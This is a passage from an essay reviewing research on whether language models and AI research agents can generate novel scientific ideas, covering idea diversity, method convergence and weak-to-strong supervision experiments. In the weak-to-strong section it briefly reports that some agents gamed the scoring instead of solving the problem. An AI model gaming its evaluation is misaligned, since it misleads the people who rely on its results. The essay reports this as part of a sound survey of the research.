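Measurements support the first premise. Newton's theory requires an object's resistance to acceleration to match the strength with which gravity pulls it. Newton confirmed this to one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than the theory predicted. Gradient descent on squared error adjusts a model in proportion to the error, so an error this small would barely change it.

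Astronomers tried to explain Mercury's motion by proposing an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks an AI looking for the shortest description of the data might have done the same. An extra planet adds only a few numbers to the description, while curved spacetime requires a new geometry and makes the theory more complicated before making it simpler. Proposing a planet was also reasonable, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by applying the same reasoning to the orbit of Uranus.

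Djajadikerta describes an experiment that supports Zahavy here. Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately without acquiring any representation of gravity.

This argument is strong against a system that improves its theory by small steps, but weaker against an agent that writes down complete theories and compares them. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century are a weak signal for gradient descent but an excellent test between complete theories, and general relativity predicts them without adjustable parameters. The agent would still have to come up with general relativity as a candidate.

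Zahavy grants that a model could do much of the other work in developing a theory. An AI that searched the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as it might flag a bug in code. It could plausibly derive the final equations if it were given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon the right approach in 1913, which delayed the theory by two years. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. The dispute is over whether they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

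### New frameworks from old parts

Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was already in print. Physicists had known since Newton that all bodies fall alike, Ernst Mach had criticised the special status of unaccelerated motion, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. Others also saw that gravity needed a new theory. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published one in 1912 and 1913, which observations later ruled out. Darwin, as Djajadikerta notes, took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. So human innovators also learned from past texts, and some built new frameworks largely by recombining existing ideas.

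Having the parts of a new framework isn't enough, however. Henri Poincaré arrived at much of the mathematics of special relativity. But in Djajadikerta's account, he missed what it meant for space and time because he wouldn't give up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. A model with the same parts could easily miss it too.

There may also be more than one route to a theory. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) summarise Yong Zheng-Xin's reply to Zahavy, which points out that Richard Feynman reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle. His derivation undermines the idea that only an imagined fall could lead to general relativity. But Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to reach, and both of his starting points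 came from earlier scientific revolutions.

In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) disputes the premise about physical experience with a case in which a model matched two apparently different structures. Given a figure about the lasting traces of gravitational waves, the model proposed that the central mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer counts such a proposal as abduction only if the prompt didn't supply the match, the model states which part corresponds to which, and the match has a consequence that someone can check afterwards. Farmer says that a single case can refute the claim that models can never do this, but does not show general scientific creativity. Both structures were already in the literature, so the case is further evidence for recombination. Balani and Panda suggest that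 Einstein's insight might have been of this kind too, since he identified the mass that resists acceleration with the mass that gravity acts on.

Balani and Panda use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in discrete amounts. They say that Planck was responding to a prediction of infinite energy in classical physics and had no data that pointed to the answer. But Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements, and then justified it with a counting method he reluctantly borrowed from Ludwig Boltzmann. The example still counts against Zahavy, because no imagined physical experience was involved, but Planck relied more on data and on Boltzmann's work than Balani and Panda acknowledge.

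Balani and Panda think language models also lack a physical penalty for being wrong. In one test they cite, a 70-billion-parameter model answered every familiar physics question correctly but only 17 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, and the uncertainty in its token probabilities hardly changed. That is a good reason not to rely on a model's confidence on unfamiliar questions. But it doesn't show that an agent couldn't learn from a failed experiment, and Balani and Panda haven't tested whether adding a penalty would improve a model's hypotheses.

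So Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is too strong. Zahavy does identify a real difficulty for current models in the physical sciences, and limits the argument to those sciences.

### Would a simulated world help?

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes an interactive world model, a neural network that generates an environment in which an agent can act. A video generator shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in its training footage. Google DeepMind's Genie also lets an agent intervene. In a more physically consistent version, an agent might cut an elevator's cable and observe what happens inside. Zahavy hopes such experiments could turn the jump into a repeatable procedure.

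But a world model also learns from past data and could inherit a framework from it. Imagine a beam of light crossing an elevator that is accelerating very fast through empty space. The floor rises while the light crosses, so to someone inside, the beam curves downwards. Einstein inferred that gravity must bend light too, which astronomers couldn't measure until the solar eclipse of 1919. The effect on Earth is far too small to see in everyday footage, so a model trained on such footage would probably draw a straight beam in an elevator standing on the ground. An agent that trusted the simulation would conclude that gravity and acceleration are different, the opposite of what Einstein concluded.

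*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests testing this more directly by giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. If it did, that would refute the claim that an AI trained on past work can't produce a new framework. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model restricted to old texts would have much less to learn from than a modern one.

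## How varied are the research ideas that models propose?

The ideas a model proposes when asked matter more to a laboratory than those it could propose in principle. Several groups have collected thousands of these ideas and compared them with human papers. The models' ideas usually cover a narrower range, though how much narrower depends on the measure. Most of the measures concern topics and methods rather than assumptions.

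### Ideas from 155 research areas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, built the largest collection, 219,655 ideas in 12 fields from mathematics to sociology. They divided the fields into 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power, by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. They then drew 11,520 sets of five related papers, published between 2020 and 2025, from these areas. An AI system read the titles and abstracts in a set and proposed a new research idea.

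Each system combined one of five language models with one of five procedures. The simplest procedure was a single prompt. AI Scientist had the model criticise and revise its idea over five rounds, and ResearchAgent developed a problem, a method and an experiment in turn. Agent Laboratory simulated a conversation between a postdoc and a doctoral student, and Co-Scientist ran a tournament between competing hypotheses. Every procedure except the single prompt could also search for more papers, but only ones no newer than the starting papers.

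To compare ideas with papers, Tang and Yang converted the research question and method of each into an embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning. They measured the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and grows as the meanings diverge.

| Measure | How it works | AI ideas | Human papers |
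|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average distance between two ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | Distance from an idea to the average of its five starting papers. The human papers are later ones that cite at least one of the five | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's topics | Share of the field's most frequent keywords in the following year (the top 10 per cent) that appear somewhere in the ideas | 28.5 per cent | 36.5 per cent |
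| Likely impact | Citation score, adjusted for research area and year. For an AI idea, this is the average score of the 20 nearest human papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas scored 7.5 per cent lower than the human papers on breadth, a measure of homogeneity, and were narrower in every field except mathematics. Mixing systems made the ideas slightly more varied. Two ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, and two from different procedures were 0.572 apart.

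The AI ideas were less distant from the starting papers in all 12 fields, by about a fifth overall. One set of five starting papers concerned graph learning, in which a neural network makes predictions about items and the links between them. Their topics included random walks, diffusion and a model called Polynormer. Using this set and Google's Gemma model, the five procedures produced PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. PolyWalk-LR combined four techniques, each of which matches one of the five papers.

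Tang and Yang also had a language model check whether each idea's research question and method already appeared in its starting papers. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4 per cent had a new method. Most of them are therefore recombinations or new methods, the second and third rungs of the ladder of novelty. But there is no matching figure for the human papers that cited the same work. Most of those papers probably kept an existing question too, since normal science consists of working on existing questions.

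### Small models, leading prompts and wording

Four of the five models are small by current standards, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters. The fifth is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Tang and Yang could afford to run only 2,400 times, all on papers from 2022. GPT-5.4 was the narrowest of the five, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, so small size doesn't explain the lack of breadth. It did better on likely impact, matching the human papers.

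The prompts may explain more of the difference in distance. Every procedure called for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's prompt called for something "unlike anything seen before". But ResearchAgent's prompt also required the model to keep one of the starting papers as its focal point. Agent Laboratory's called for a very simple experiment and a list of the machine learning models it would use, whether the topic was forest governance or Banach spaces. The human authors had no such instructions. A later paper may cite one of the five only because it used a dataset from it, and may be about a different subject. So part of the difference comes from comparing models that were given these instructions with people who were free to change the subject.

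Embeddings also respond to wording. In an example about fitness from Deng and colleagues, two people used different words to suggest eating more fruit, and their sentences had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 is the maximum. A model used much the same words to suggest a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, and these scored 0.71. In Deng and colleagues' data, the gap between people and a model was two to three times as large with embeddings as with a measure based on meaning. Tang and Yang reduced this problem by first having Gemma summarise every idea and paper in the same format, but a gap of 7.5 per cent is small enough that some of it could still be style.

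The other two measures are of little use for judging paradigm conservatism. One checks how many of the next year's most common topics the ideas cover, which rewards popular ideas, and a proposal for a new framework would probably score nothing. Llama 3.1, the smallest and oldest of the models, covered the most. The impact comparison is weaker still, because it compares the average citations of an AI idea's 20 neighbours with the actual citations of the human papers. Averaging smooths out the rare successes, and among human papers the neighbours' average had a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own citations. The overall score of 0.387 is also lower than any of the five procedures' scores (0.411 to 0.427), which is odd for an average.

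The findings that hold up are a modest lack of breadth in the models' ideas and a clearer tendency to stay near the starting papers. That tendency is consistent with the anchoring that Wang and colleagues traced to individual papers in a prompt.

### A preference for connecting things

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas by kind instead of by distance. For each of 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and had them propose new ideas.

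Another model then gave every human and AI idea two labels. The first was one of seven reasons for doing the research, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, or a need to connect separate literatures. The second was one of seven kinds of contribution, such as a synthesis, a formal derivation, a new artefact or an optimisation. On a sample of 150 papers, the labels agreed well with the judgement of two of the researchers.

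Only 12.1 per cent of the human ideas aimed to connect separate literatures, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the ideas from each model. Synthesis was the main contribution in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models'. Chen, Zhao and Cohan measure how varied the ideas are with normalised entropy, which is 1 when a source's ideas are spread equally across all seven labels and 0 when they all have the same label. For the reasons behind the ideas, human papers scored 0.926 and the models scored 0.550 to 0.758. For the main contributions, human papers scored 0.920 and the models scored 0.723 to 0.879.

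Two models proposed a narrower range of ideas when they reasoned before answering. The share of ideas that connected literatures rose from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models also moved further from the human pattern when they worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Weak proposals don't fully explain this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a specific bottleneck slightly more often than the human papers did and wrote less boilerplate, but it also favoured ideas that connected literatures.

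Chen, Zhao and Cohan had a model reduce each idea to one sentence, then looked at what the idea proposed to do. Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed to "integrate" in 34.2 per cent of cases, compared with 2.4 per cent for human ideas. They proposed to "replace" in only 0.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.1 per cent for human ideas. Integrating two methods leaves both in place, while replacing a method involves deciding that something is wrong with it. Most replacements in machine learning are small, such as a new component inside a standard network, and don't threaten any paradigm. But a researcher who rarely proposes replacing anything seems unlikely to propose replacing a field's basic assumptions.

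The design exaggerates the difference somewhat. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which invites ideas that connect them, though other wordings gave similar results. A model described the human ideas by reading the finished papers and reporting, among other things, how each departed from earlier work, so it could easily have described a project that began as a combination of two methods as something else. The human ideas also came from thousands of teams, and any one team would presumably repeat its favourite approaches too if it had to propose 11,683 ideas. The models' narrower range would still matter if one model ended up doing the work of thousands of teams.

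### Different models, similar answers

Using several models may restore only some variety, because models from different companies often give similar answers too, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, repeating each request 50 times, and reported in detail on 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same one word for word.

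These requests were for things like slogans and metaphors, not research ideas. The numbers also need a better baseline, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with random pairs of answers, which naturally have little in common. They acknowledge in the current version of their paper that this comparison only gives a sense of the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, because they answered the same request in a similar style. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. Neither group collected human answers to the same requests.

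In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Of the 12 topics they tried, time was also among those with the least varied answers. Most of the rarer metaphors came from a few models that listed several, and the river appeared in 85.1 per cent of answers that gave only one metaphor. The river is therefore a strong favourite, but alternatives do appear under an ordinary prompt, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that other prompts reliably increased the measured variety.

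There is less evidence on research ideas, but it points the same way. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the same earlier papers, Chen, Zhao and Cohan found an average similarity of 0.83 between their ideas. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. Some of the extra similarity between the models will be shared style, but the result still makes it less likely that a second model will supply what the first one missed.

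### Missing the published solution

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, report a result that seems hard to reconcile with the findings above. They took 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, and had a model restate each paper's problem without the solution. A solver model then worked on the problem without searching the literature, while critics sent back weak drafts. According to an LLM judge, the best solver (OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) produced an acceptable solution for more than 70 per cent of the problems. It matched the published solution no more than 19 per cent of the time.

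Mishra and colleagues also showed 20 researchers unlabelled AI and human solutions to problems from the following year's conference. The researchers judged the AI solution more original in 65.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Mishra and colleagues take the two results together as evidence that models explore rather than recall.

The low match rate is evidence against simple copying, but a model can miss the published solution and still be entirely conventional, because most problems have several conventional solutions. If a problem has eight standard approaches, and the researchers and the model each choose one at random, they will agree 12.5 per cent of the time, even though both stay within the field's framework. Conference reviewers also look for novelty, so the published solution may be one that a conventional researcher would miss.

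In one example from *AInstein*, a paper made a graph network's confidence estimates more reliable with ideas from spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of brain cells. The models instead proposed established Bayesian methods, which are sound and well explored. Another paper made AI agents faster by borrowing speculative execution, in which a computer processor starts on a likely next step before it is clear whether that step will be needed. The models suggested storing earlier results and compiling the code. Two models did independently propose one less obvious solution, which was to put a type of associative memory into curved, hyperbolic space.

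Chen, Zhao and Cohan find that models connect things too much, yet models also miss links between distant fields. Perhaps models readily combine methods that appear together in the papers they are given, but seldom bring in a method from a distant field without a hint. Mishra and colleagues show only a few cases of these missed links, so it is hard to know how common they are.

The originality ratings also deserve some caution, because agreement among the 20 researchers was only fair (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and nobody had built any of the AI solutions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), novelty scores dropped significantly more for models' ideas than for experts' ideas after 43 researchers carried them out.

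### What widens the range

Deng and colleagues trace the narrowness to two causes. First, training merges everyone's knowledge, so every new session starts from the same place, whereas a birdwatcher and a software engineer would start from different places. Second, early ideas constrain later ones, an effect called fixation that also occurs in people. Either cause could produce the kind of repetition that Si, Yang and Hashimoto found in an earlier study, where only about 200 of a model's 4,000 research ideas were distinct.

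Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and did the same with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o. They classified each product by its area of fitness, the psychological need it served and its form, which allows 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89. Telling each session to answer as a different fitness entrepreneur raised the model's total to 164. Using random ordinary identities instead, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as the human total.

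With an ordinary identity, the model's later ideas in each session stayed closer to its first ones. Each new product could add up to three new categories to a session's list. People and the plain model both added an average of 1.02 per product, while the model with an ordinary identity added 0.88. Asking the model for ten short titles, then having it make them bolder and more different from each other before writing them out, raised the average to 1.35 for the plain model and 1.07 for the model with an identity.

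With both remedies, 83 model sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people and 85 for the model without the remedies. People who followed the same revision procedure covered 184, so it didn't help them. Some of the model's gain seems to come from producing all ten ideas together, because the gain was smaller when the model wrote them one at a time.

The remedies matter more for newer models, whose first ideas vary less. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten sessions of gpt-5.6-sol, a recent reasoning model. The lowest possible figure is three, so nearly every gpt-5.6-sol session opened with the same kind of product. The remedies still worked on this model, but it is not known whether they would work as well for research ideas or how they affect quality.

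A more popular approach is to let several agents discuss a problem. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* on more than 10,000 research proposals across 20 topics, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different proposals a set effectively contains. For a set of 50, it ranges from 1 if all the proposals are identical to 50 if they have nothing in common. When five experts judged which of two sets was more varied, the score agreed with them 87 per cent of the time.

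Teams of agents playing junior researchers of equal rank scored 8.08 for the variety of their proposals. Teams playing experts from different disciplines scored 4.65, and teams with a senior leader were about as narrow. An LLM judge rated the interdisciplinary teams somewhat higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Senior agents produced more varied proposals than junior ones when all of them could talk as equals, so the narrowing came from combining expertise with a hierarchy or fixed roles, not from seniority alone.

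Increasing the team from three agents to seven added only roughly 0.2 of a distinct proposal, because the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which took the total from about 3.1 to 3.3. Dense communication made the agents agree too early. Having each agent write down its ideas before reading anyone else's helped, as did splitting the team into subgroups. But GPT-5.1's ideas stayed in much the same narrow region whatever the arrangement.

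Putting agents on an interdisciplinary team made their ideas narrower, whereas giving separate sessions different identities made the ideas more varied, even though the two setups sound similar. The likely reason is that the sessions in the fitness experiment never saw each other's work, while the interdisciplinary agents talked until their discussion became a single proposal. A laboratory that wants variety should probably keep its agents apart for longer than feels efficient.

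A system can also choose among ideas after generating them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built a system that suggests a research direction to each member of a community. It profiles each person from their publications, generates several candidates, and picks one that suits the person and differs from what it has already suggested to others. For 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between a suggestion and its closest neighbour was 0.608, compared with 0.704 for simple prompting. Penalising similarity hardly changed how well the suggestions suited the researchers, though a language model judged the fit.

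### More topics, but perhaps the same assumptions

The remedies add variety of topic and approach, but there is no good evidence that they vary the underlying assumptions, partly because nobody has looked. Deng and colleagues counted combinations of 28 predefined categories, so a product that fit none of them would not have counted as new. Chen, Tong and colleagues relied mainly on embeddings, which don't show whether proposals share an assumption. Xu and colleagues favour directions that a researcher already has the skills and reading to pursue, which if anything protects that researcher's assumptions.

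Tang and Yang came closest to testing this when they counted how many of the research questions that models proposed were new. The share was low across procedures that included self-criticism, literature search, dialogue and tournaments. But a new question can rest on old assumptions. They also did not try giving agents separate identities or having them write before they talk.

Giving models separate identities might help here. One of the random identities in the fitness experiment was a prize-winning ink chemist, and a model answering as an ink chemist could conceivably propose an image classifier made of chemical reactions. A user could also ask for a researcher who rejects gradient descent, but would first have to notice that gradient descent was optional. Testing this would require listing a field's main assumptions and counting how many ideas drop at least one of them, with and without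 assigned identities.

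## Which methods do AI agents choose when they carry out research?

In most studies of completed work, agents pick standard methods, combine them competently and stay with them. Experiments could draw agents away from the familiar methods that fill their proposals, because a measured result doesn't depend on how often a method appears in the literature. It is harder to establish whether agents stay with standard methods because they are the best available.

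### Three novel solutions out of 252

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 36 tasks with time limits of two to twelve hours. Seven tasks involved developing AI models, fifteen involved speeding up software, ten were puzzles and four involved programming graphics chips. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting program and an expert's reference solution. An automatic checker scored the agent's work from 0 to 1 relative to both. Each model tried every task three times, for 756 runs in total.

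To look for novelty, Li and colleagues kept the best of each model's three attempts at each task, which left 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes, the history of saved versions and the agent's journal, then sorted each solution into one of eight categories. These included changing only settings, replacing a crude routine with a textbook algorithm, and stacking several known techniques. A solution counted as novel only if its core idea went beyond what a competent practitioner would recognise as a known technique for the task. Borrowing a method from a distant field or turning the problem into a different kind of problem could qualify, but an unusually fast version of a standard method did not. Li and colleagues instructed Opus to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and they checked every candidate for novelty by hand.

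Only three solutions (1.2 per cent) passed. Stacking known techniques was the largest category for every model, with 111 solutions. In a task about searching text quickly, for example, Opus 4.7 built an inverted index, the textbook structure that lists the documents containing each word, and then spent more than 20 rounds adding about a dozen known speed-ups.

The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. All three used familiar components in an unexpected way. Kimi's agent, which had to predict the next frame of a video, estimated how the picture was moving and warped the current frame to match. Video researchers have used that idea for years, so it was novel only by comparison with the usual approach to this task. Li and colleagues checked only the candidates that Opus had marked as novel, so they would have missed any novel solution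 that Opus had labelled as stacking. They also didn't apply the same test to human solutions.

*When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared methods designed by AI agents with a collection of known human methods, describing each method as a set of choices, one for each module of the design. Of the agents' methods, 45.3 per cent matched a human method in every module and another 28.4 per cent differed in one module. Only 4.7 per cent included a choice found in none of the human methods. But 57.2 per cent of the methods from one agent, MLEvolve, differed from the nearest human method in at least three modules. Agents can evidently move some distance from human designs, though that alone doesn't make their methods better.

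### What a fixed score leaves room for

The tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* gave agents little reason to look for new ideas. In the text-search task, GPT-5.5 got the maximum score of 1.0 with the textbook answer, an inverted index, and a few small additions, so a new framework could not have scored higher. Opus 4.7 also scored 1.0 with its dozen extra speed-ups.

The graphics-chip tasks had more room for improvement, since the models' best attempts averaged between 0.31 and 0.72. Yet none of the three novel solutions came from these tasks. The agents had trouble getting their changes to work there, so they may have lacked the skill to try anything unusual.

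Some tasks also fix much of the method. In one, the agent had to train a particular model with a particular reinforcement learning algorithm, and could edit only two files. An agent can reach the first three rungs of the ladder of novelty in such a task, but it can't ask a new research question. Li and colleagues accept that their conclusions mainly concern this kind of optimisation and may not extend to open-ended science.

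Agents may keep to obvious approaches even without a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two human papers and hundreds of hours of computing. The people who wrote those papers noted that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents produced some minor interesting findings but didn't substantively answer either question. They also committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had required them to spend a minimum time exploring. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but here the agents mostly kept to the obvious approach when they had room to depart from it.

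### Nine agents on one alignment problem

The clearest evidence about convergence comes from weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in alignment research. Relying on a narrow range of methods in this field could also hold back safety work. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which makes many mistakes. The aim is for the strong model to outperform the weaker one.

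The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher that gets 60 per cent of the answers right, a student that gets 75 per cent and a ceiling of 80 per cent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion. The models predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

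The people in this study tuned existing methods while the agents could invent their own, so it did not test which group was more original. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions for scoring. In both this study and *Beyond Final Scores*, some agents gamed the scoring instead of solving the problem.

The best method carried over to other data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second method the researchers tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

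Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, using the strong model's judgements as evidence. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's judgements on the production data were too weak to correct the labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them might have helped. The result fits their observation that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, though one failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' other methods would fail.

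### Different starting points for each agent

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. The other team received no such directions.

Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), distillation and data filtering. The researchers then measured how widely the agents had spread out at each moment using Shannon entropy:

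H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working in a family, and the sum runs over all the families in use. If nine agents each work in a different family, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training, two on distillation and one on data filtering, the three terms are 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35, so H is 1.22 bits. About 2.3 equally popular families would give the same H. If all nine work on self-training, H is zero.

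The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training. The team with directions kept using a wider range, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The undirected agents still reached almost three times the human baseline despite their narrower focus.

In earlier development runs, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. That pool also leaned heavily towards self-training, and agents that worked from it did much worse. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed when the agents tried them.

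The comparison involved only one team of each kind. The directions also came from human researchers, so part of the gain may reflect good advice rather than variety. Giving nine agents the same well-chosen direction, or nine randomly chosen directions, would help to separate these two explanations.

Like the diversity measures for proposals, entropy over families can't show whether agents share an assumption such as reliance on gradient descent. But one method, with a PGR of 0.93, used gradient descent only at the start, then switched to an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the model's parameters and moves towards those that work better. Evolution strategies are a minority approach in machine learning. The agents used one successfully, and the researchers don't mention anyone asking them to question gradient descent.

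Wen and colleagues use these results to question the common objection that AI models lack research taste, the ability to tell which ideas will work. If taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, they write, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Anthropic adds that running many cheap experiments could compensate for poor taste. This is plausible when an agent can test an idea in a few hours and compare results using an objective score. In a field where each test takes years, someone has to choose which ideas to test. The researchers' directions may also have supplied some of the taste the agents lacked.

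They call some of the agents' ideas "alien", meaning that people would probably not have thought of them. Their example is Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75 by training the student on only half of the examples. To choose that half, it checks four things:

- whether the teacher's label is predictable from the strong model's internal representation of the example
- whether similar examples have the same label
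- how many similar examples there are
- whether the teacher was moderately confident

Each check uses ordinary statistics, but the combination is unusual. So an idea can surprise experts and still be on the second or third rung of the ladder. Wen and colleagues found all the agents' ideas understandable, but they expect ideas that are harder to understand if developers reward only results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also found convergence. Over ten runs, agents working on a given failure settled on one training method. They reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which the paper calls the exploratory phase. But entropy fell only slightly during the run, staying near half of its maximum, so the early gains may simply have been the easiest ones.

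### One method in most economics papers

Agents in economics favour one method, difference-in-differences, even more clearly. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 papers written entirely by AI in the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Almost three-quarters of the AI papers used this method, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar group that wasn't. If employment falls by 1 per cent in a state that raises its minimum wage and by 3 per cent in a neighbouring state that doesn't, the estimated effect is a gain of 2 percentage points. The method assumes that employment in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the increase.

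| Main method | AI papers (per cent) | Human papers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 74 | 24 |
| Regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and below a cut-off | 11 | 15 |
| Several methods together | 6 | 20 |
| Instrumental variables, which use an outside influence on the suspected cause | 5 | 17 |
| Description without a causal design | 2 | 10 |
| Randomised trial | 0.2 | 10 |

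Some of the difference arises because a program that works with existing data can't easily recruit people for a randomised trial. But leaving out trials raises the share of difference-in-differences in research by humans only to about 27 per cent.

A more serious complication is that the Zurich system looks for policy changes and other natural experiments to study, and difference-in-differences suits many of these. Li acknowledges this but also suspects that the models absorbed the method as a default from their training text. The data can't separate the two explanations. The human papers are also a small, highly selective sample, and ordinary working papers might be less varied.

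Li argues that researchers who know few methods ask a narrower range of questions, because someone who knows only difference-in-differences will ask about policies that began on a particular date. This could partly explain why the ideas in the AI papers scored lower than those in human papers, although the scores came from models trained mainly on publication decisions in management research. Another model scored how well the papers carried out their ideas. The AI papers scored about the same as the human ones for checking whether results held up under different assumptions (3.91 against 3.98 out of 5), but much lower for explaining why an effect occurs (3.32 against 4.20).

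### Does changing the variety change the results?

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 agent runs on 75 Kaggle machine learning competitions. For each run, they recorded which type of model the agent planned to train in each of its initial ideas, up to five. Agents that planned a wider mix of model types, as measured by entropy, won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. But agents using more capable language models also proposed more varied ideas, so the correlation could reflect general ability rather than the variety itself.

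The procedure a language model followed also affected its choice of methods. When OpenAI's o3 used a procedure called AIDE, 70 per cent of its first ideas used either decision trees or convolutional networks. When it used another procedure, AIRA, the four most common approaches made up a similar share.

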